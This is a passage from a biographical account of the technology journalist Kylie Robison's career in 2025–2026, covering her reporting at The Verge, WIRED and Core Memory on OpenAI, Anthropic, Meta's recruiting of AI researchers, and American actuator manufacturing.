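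Nine months later, in January 2026, Forbes supported Robison and Heath's report, citing its own unnamed sources who said that OpenAI was still developing a social network and that the work was at a very early stage. Fewer than 10 people were on the team, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Working on Social Media Network That Could Require Creepy Eye Scans*. By then, OpenAI wanted a network without bots, open only to people who could prove they were human, possibly by having their irises scanned, according to The News' *OpenAI wants to create biometric social network to kill X’s bot problem* (2026). Robison and Heath had described a feed for AI-generated images, so either the plan had changed a good deal or Forbes's sources knew about a different part of it.

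OpenAI's priorities then moved away from consumer apps. The app for its video generator, Sora, quickly went viral after launching in September 2025, but on March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would close the app. The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The following day, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) called the closure the biggest sign yet that OpenAI was giving up showy consumer products for more practical business ones. A social network would fit poorly with that strategy, though Forbes's account shows that the project had continued for more than nine months.

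### Leaving The Verge

Robison moved to WIRED that April. Roush dated her arrival to about the end of March, but he was probably rounding. She still had a byline at The Verge on April 15, so mid-April is a better estimate. She had been at The Verge for a little over 11 months.

On June 2, Roush (2025) reported in *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter* that Hayden Field was joining from CNBC. Field had the same title as Robison and much the same job, though the notice doesn't mention Robison. Field was to lead coverage of the biggest companies in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and to report on how people used the technology and how regulators responded.

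Field had more experience covering AI than Robison did when she joined. At CNBC, Field had closely followed the rise of generative AI, including Musk's fundraising for xAI, a federal inquiry into the large AI companies, and complaints by OpenAI's employees about donating their equity. Patel, who had welcomed Robison for her energy and ability to break news, praised Field for "deep sourcing and sharp analysis".

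## WIRED, independent writing and Core Memory, 2025 to 2026

Six days after The Verge published the scoop about OpenAI's social network, WIRED announced that it had hired Robison as a senior correspondent. Roush (2025), in *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent*, reprinted the memo that executive editor Brian Barrett sent to WIRED's staff on Monday, April 21. Robison was to start on April 28, later than her last articles at The Verge would suggest. She therefore spent about five months at WIRED, not the six that Roush later reported.

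Barrett told his staff they had probably seen Robison's social network scoop, and he praised her work on Peloton, X and Humane. He is the second source to credit her with the Peloton investigation, although he may have relied on her résumé.

Her new beat was "the business of AI", by which Barrett meant what goes on inside the companies. Among her colleagues, Will Knight already wrote about the future of AI, Kate Knibbs about AI and copyright, and Reece Rogers about consumer applications. At The Verge, Robison had covered nearly all of this, including product launches, so the WIRED job was narrower and closer to what she did best. She reported to Zoë Schiffer on the business desk.

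Barrett also wrote that Robison would launch a newsletter "in the coming months", with scoops and exclusive reporting on OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the other major AI companies. It's unclear whether she did. Neither Roush's notice of her departure nor her profile at Core Memory mentions a WIRED newsletter. Both are short, so the omission is weak evidence, but she may well have left before the newsletter started.

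In her fourth week, Robison covered Anthropic's first developer conference, in San Francisco on May 22. According to Anthropic's agenda (2025), it opened with a 90-minute keynote by chief executive Dario Amodei, four people from the company's product side and a guest from the code-hosting company GitHub. Later sessions included a beginner's class on writing prompts and a panel of startups that built products with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Such conferences mostly give reporters the company's own account of itself, but Robison's two main stories of the summer were about documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept internal.

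### OpenAI's unpublished paper on AGI

On June 27, 2025, WIRED published Robison's article "OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations". A clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would reduce Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had developed AGI.

The Financial Times had already reported that Microsoft wanted the clause removed and was considering walking away from talks with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI had considered invoking the clause on the basis of an AI coding agent, and had discussed publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. Robison added that the dispute extended to OpenAI's research.

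Her article concerned an internal paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out a scale for classifying AI systems by how advanced they were. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarizes her sources' account that the paper made specific claims about what future AI would be able to do, and that these could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare later that it had achieved AGI. Presumably the worry was that Microsoft could hold OpenAI to its published scale if the board declared AGI for a system that fell short of the top levels.

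Several anonymous sources told Robison that people inside OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold the paper back. Lindsay McCallum, an OpenAI spokesperson, said it was "not accurate" that the company had done so to protect the partnership. Another source said the paper was held back because it didn't meet OpenAI's technical standards.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Robison's sources called the partnership only one reason for shelving the paper. But they had also seen signs that the paper was nearly finished. Late in 2024, OpenAI hired a copy editor to work on it and had visuals made for a blog post announcing it. Companies don't usually pay for that while they still doubt the research, so the technical explanation looks incomplete, though doubts could have come up late. McCallum's denial remains the only statement from a named person on either side.

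Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter four months later, after Robison had left WIRED. Fortune (2025) reported on October 28 that Microsoft would take a 27% stake in OpenAI's restructured for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, while OpenAI's nonprofit kept control. Microsoft would also keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI, so an early declaration of AGI would no longer cut Microsoft off, which had been the main threat in the old clause.

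### Anthropic and Gulf investment

In July, Robison reported on a Slack message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would "enrich dictators". He thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

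The sourcing was stronger than in the AGI story because WIRED had the chief executive's own words. The message's implications for Anthropic were more debatable. The Decoder compared it with Amodei's earlier view that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

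"Reversal" is a bit strong, because Amodei's earlier argument was about who controls powerful AI, and an investor with a small stake and no vote doesn't control it. A large investor can still gain influence, though, and Amodei counted the money flowing back to those governments as a real drawback. Futurism also overstated the message when it wrote that he was "taking money" from dictators, since he had said only that Anthropic would look for the money.

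### The TBPN interview

WIRED reported on another leaked memo that summer, in a story that is easy to credit to Robison by mistake. Techmeme's *Memo* lists the byline as Schiffer's. According to Axios (2025), Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on Friday, June 27, days after reports that four others had left for Meta. On Saturday, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He promised to fight to keep people, within reason, and wrote that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", meaning it was reconsidering pay.

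Robison discussed the memo two days later on TBPN, an online talk show about the technology business. It was one of the few times while at WIRED that she gave her own opinion of the companies she covered. The fullest account, TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), is a summary without quotations, so it gives her arguments but not her wording. It is also not very careful. It dates Chen's memo to Sunday, seems to confuse Amodei with another AI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, and states as fact that OpenAI "suppressed" the AGI paper because of Microsoft, which is more than her sources had claimed.

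Much of the interview was about money. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times had both reported that Meta was offering individual researchers $100 million. Robison said she had not seen an offer letter with that figure and would want to see one before reporting it herself. She assumed such a package would be paid over several years rather than as a lump sum, with terms that let Meta take some of it back.

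That is a stricter standard than the one she applied at Fortune to X's $1 fee, but the difference is reasonable because nobody outside Meta could check a private offer. Both the recruiter and the recruit also had reasons to let reports of a large offer spread.

She agreed with critics that Chen's memo was defensive. Chen dwelt on how Meta structured its offers and asked employees to report any approach, when he could have reminded them that OpenAI had lost senior people before and still led the consumer market. She thought the tone probably reflected pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was calling researchers personally, and OpenAI was about to close for a company-wide break.

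Robison doubted that Zuckerberg would get researchers of the caliber of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company. She argued that the people most committed to AGI believe they are building something that could transform or endanger the world, and that they might not want to build it for Zuckerberg at any price. (She also guessed that EU employment law had kept a team based in Switzerland off Meta's published list of hires. Switzerland isn't in the EU, so either she or the summary was wrong about that.)

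Robison couldn't confirm during the interview whether Meta would hire Daniel Gross, an investor who was also missing from the list. Meta did hire him, and by May 2026 he was among the senior figures in its AI effort. By then, she was asking on a podcast why a company with so much talent had not produced a better model.

### Leaving WIRED

Roush reported on September 30, 2025, that Robison had left WIRED and was writing on KylieBytes.com. His notice gives no reason for her departure.

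On November 13, Barrett announced that Maxwell Zeff, a reporter at the technology site TechCrunch, would join WIRED the following Monday as a senior writer covering the business of AI. Zeff would take over Robison's beat, though not necessarily as her replacement. Barrett introduced him much as he had introduced Robison, as someone who broke news. "Few people have delivered more scoops at such a critical time," he wrote in the memo, which Roush (2025) reprinted in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*.

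Robison's time writing for her own site is the least documented stage of her career. Roush named the site but didn't describe its contents, and Robison's Core Memory profile omits it, giving WIRED as her previous job. The site was her main outlet for about ten weeks at most. On December 10, Roush reported that Robison had joined Core Memory, crediting the news to Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status.

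### Core Memory

Ashlee Vance had spent two decades covering science and technology for The Economist, The New York Times and Bloomberg Businessweek. He also wrote a best-selling biography of Musk and made films for HBO and Netflix. Core Memory publishes articles, videos and a podcast, and covers much more than AI. In May and June 2026, its podcast episodes covered reversing liver damage, recycling car batteries and defending against bioweapons.

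Robison is a writer and host at Core Memory. Her profile mentions long features and on-camera interviews on subjects such as "America's actuator crisis", OpenAI's restructuring and the attempt to build a domestic drone industry. When CodeTV introduced her on May 26, 2026, it cited the major technology stories she had broken for her previous employers. The latest dated record of her at Core Memory is a podcast episode from June 10.

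#### The actuator feature

That episode included a discussion of her reporting for Core Memory's *This Is Why America Can’t Have Robots And Other Nice Things*. The article is about actuators, the machine parts that turn energy into motion. Electric actuators usually combine a motor, electronics that control how fast and how hard it turns, and gears that reduce speed to increase force. Robots need an actuator in every joint, and most of the world's supply comes from China. The article compares two American startups that want to change that reliance on China but disagree about how.

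Westmag, in South San Francisco, wants to make motors and then actuators in the United States. Its cofounder David Hansen argues that at a large enough scale, the cost of almost any product falls toward the cost of its raw materials, so the cost of American labor would no longer matter much. Westmag therefore copies standard Chinese designs and tries to combine the orders of many customers. Its other founder, Jordan Sanders, expected to be making tens of thousands of motors a month by the end of 2026, though both founders agreed that this would not be enough.

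Atlas Motion Systems designs its motors in Long Beach, California, and builds them at its own factory in the Philippines. Tom Baron, a co-founder, thinks trying to make everything in America is a little silly. He told Robison that Atlas had paid Protolabs, an American company, $3,500 for ten copies of a part, and that a machine shop in the Philippines later made 50 for $16, which works out to less than a thousandth of the price per piece.

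Baron is the only source for the comparison, and it's a poor test of Hansen's theory, which is about very large orders. A supplier filling an order for ten pieces has to recover all its setup costs from those ten. Robison also notes that Protolabs manufactures in several countries, including China, so the higher price isn't clearly an American price. Baron's other evidence is more relevant to the disagreement. He says that hiring a machinist took six months at his last American employer, and that in the Philippines Atlas finds ten qualified candidates in a day. Large orders alone would not give Westmag the workers to fill them.

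Robison's methods had changed along with her subject. At WIRED, she had relied on people who were not allowed to speak to the press. For the actuator article, she visited a workshop, went to a party for hardware engineers and interviewed founders who were glad to be quoted. This access let her explain how a motor is made, down to the stacked sheets of steel at its core, but it also made her dependent on people with something to sell. She was openly fond of them, writing, "Hardware nerds, I've decided, are my favorite kind."

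Robison disclosed in the article that Jim Belosic, the chief executive of the metal parts company SendCutSend, has invested in Westmag, and that SendCutSend sponsors Core Memory. Vance's notes to the June 10 episode of *Core Memory* carry an advertisement for SendCutSend but don't mention Belosic's investment. They also put actuators at roughly 60% of a humanoid robot's cost, the top of the 40% to 60% range in Robison's article.

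#### Opinions in her own voice

Core Memory lets its writers use the first person, and Robison's opinions are much easier to find there than in her reporting for WIRED. In the actuator article, she wrote that she had gone from skeptic to "acolyte" on American manufacturing, and credited visits to companies such as Brinc, a drone maker, and Ulysses with changing her mind. She thought the United States should stop inventing its own motors and produce the standard Chinese designs by the million. This is close to Westmag's strategy, so she was not neutral between the two startups, although she gave Atlas's objections plenty of room.

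She was more doubtful about the robots themselves. Companies sold somewhere between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and some analysts expect sales to grow rapidly. "I'm personally not betting on a humanoid feeding my cat for me by 2030," she wrote. Her concern about actuators would apply even without humanoids, since drones and electric cars also need motors.

She and Vance still regularly discuss the AI labs on the podcast. Minutes before they recorded the May 22, 2026 episode, news broke that OpenAI had won Musk's lawsuit against it. They debated whether OpenAI's change from a nonprofit that shared its technology into a for-profit company was an "original sin" or the only way to pay for computing power. The verdict did not resolve that question, because OpenAI won on the ground that Musk had sued too late. Vance's text messages with Altman had come up in the evidence.

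In the same episode they discussed a university audience that had booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, off a commencement stage. According to the episode notes, everyone Robison's age seems to hate AI, and the two hosts wondered whether that came from misinformation or from legitimate anger about jobs and data centers. That remark is about her generation and doesn't show whether she shares the feeling. Her views on AI safety are harder still to establish, since Amodei's and Murati's warnings are not hers and her recorded opinions are mostly about hiring, hype and manufacturing.

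Even the podcast notes don't reliably show which host held which opinion, since Vance wrote some of them in his own voice and often combined the two hosts' views. On May 22 the hosts also discussed a report that xAI had failed to pay employees the $420 it promised them for giving their tax returns to its chatbot, Grok. According to the notes, one host would never trust a chatbot with their finances and the other already had, but it is unclear which was Robison.
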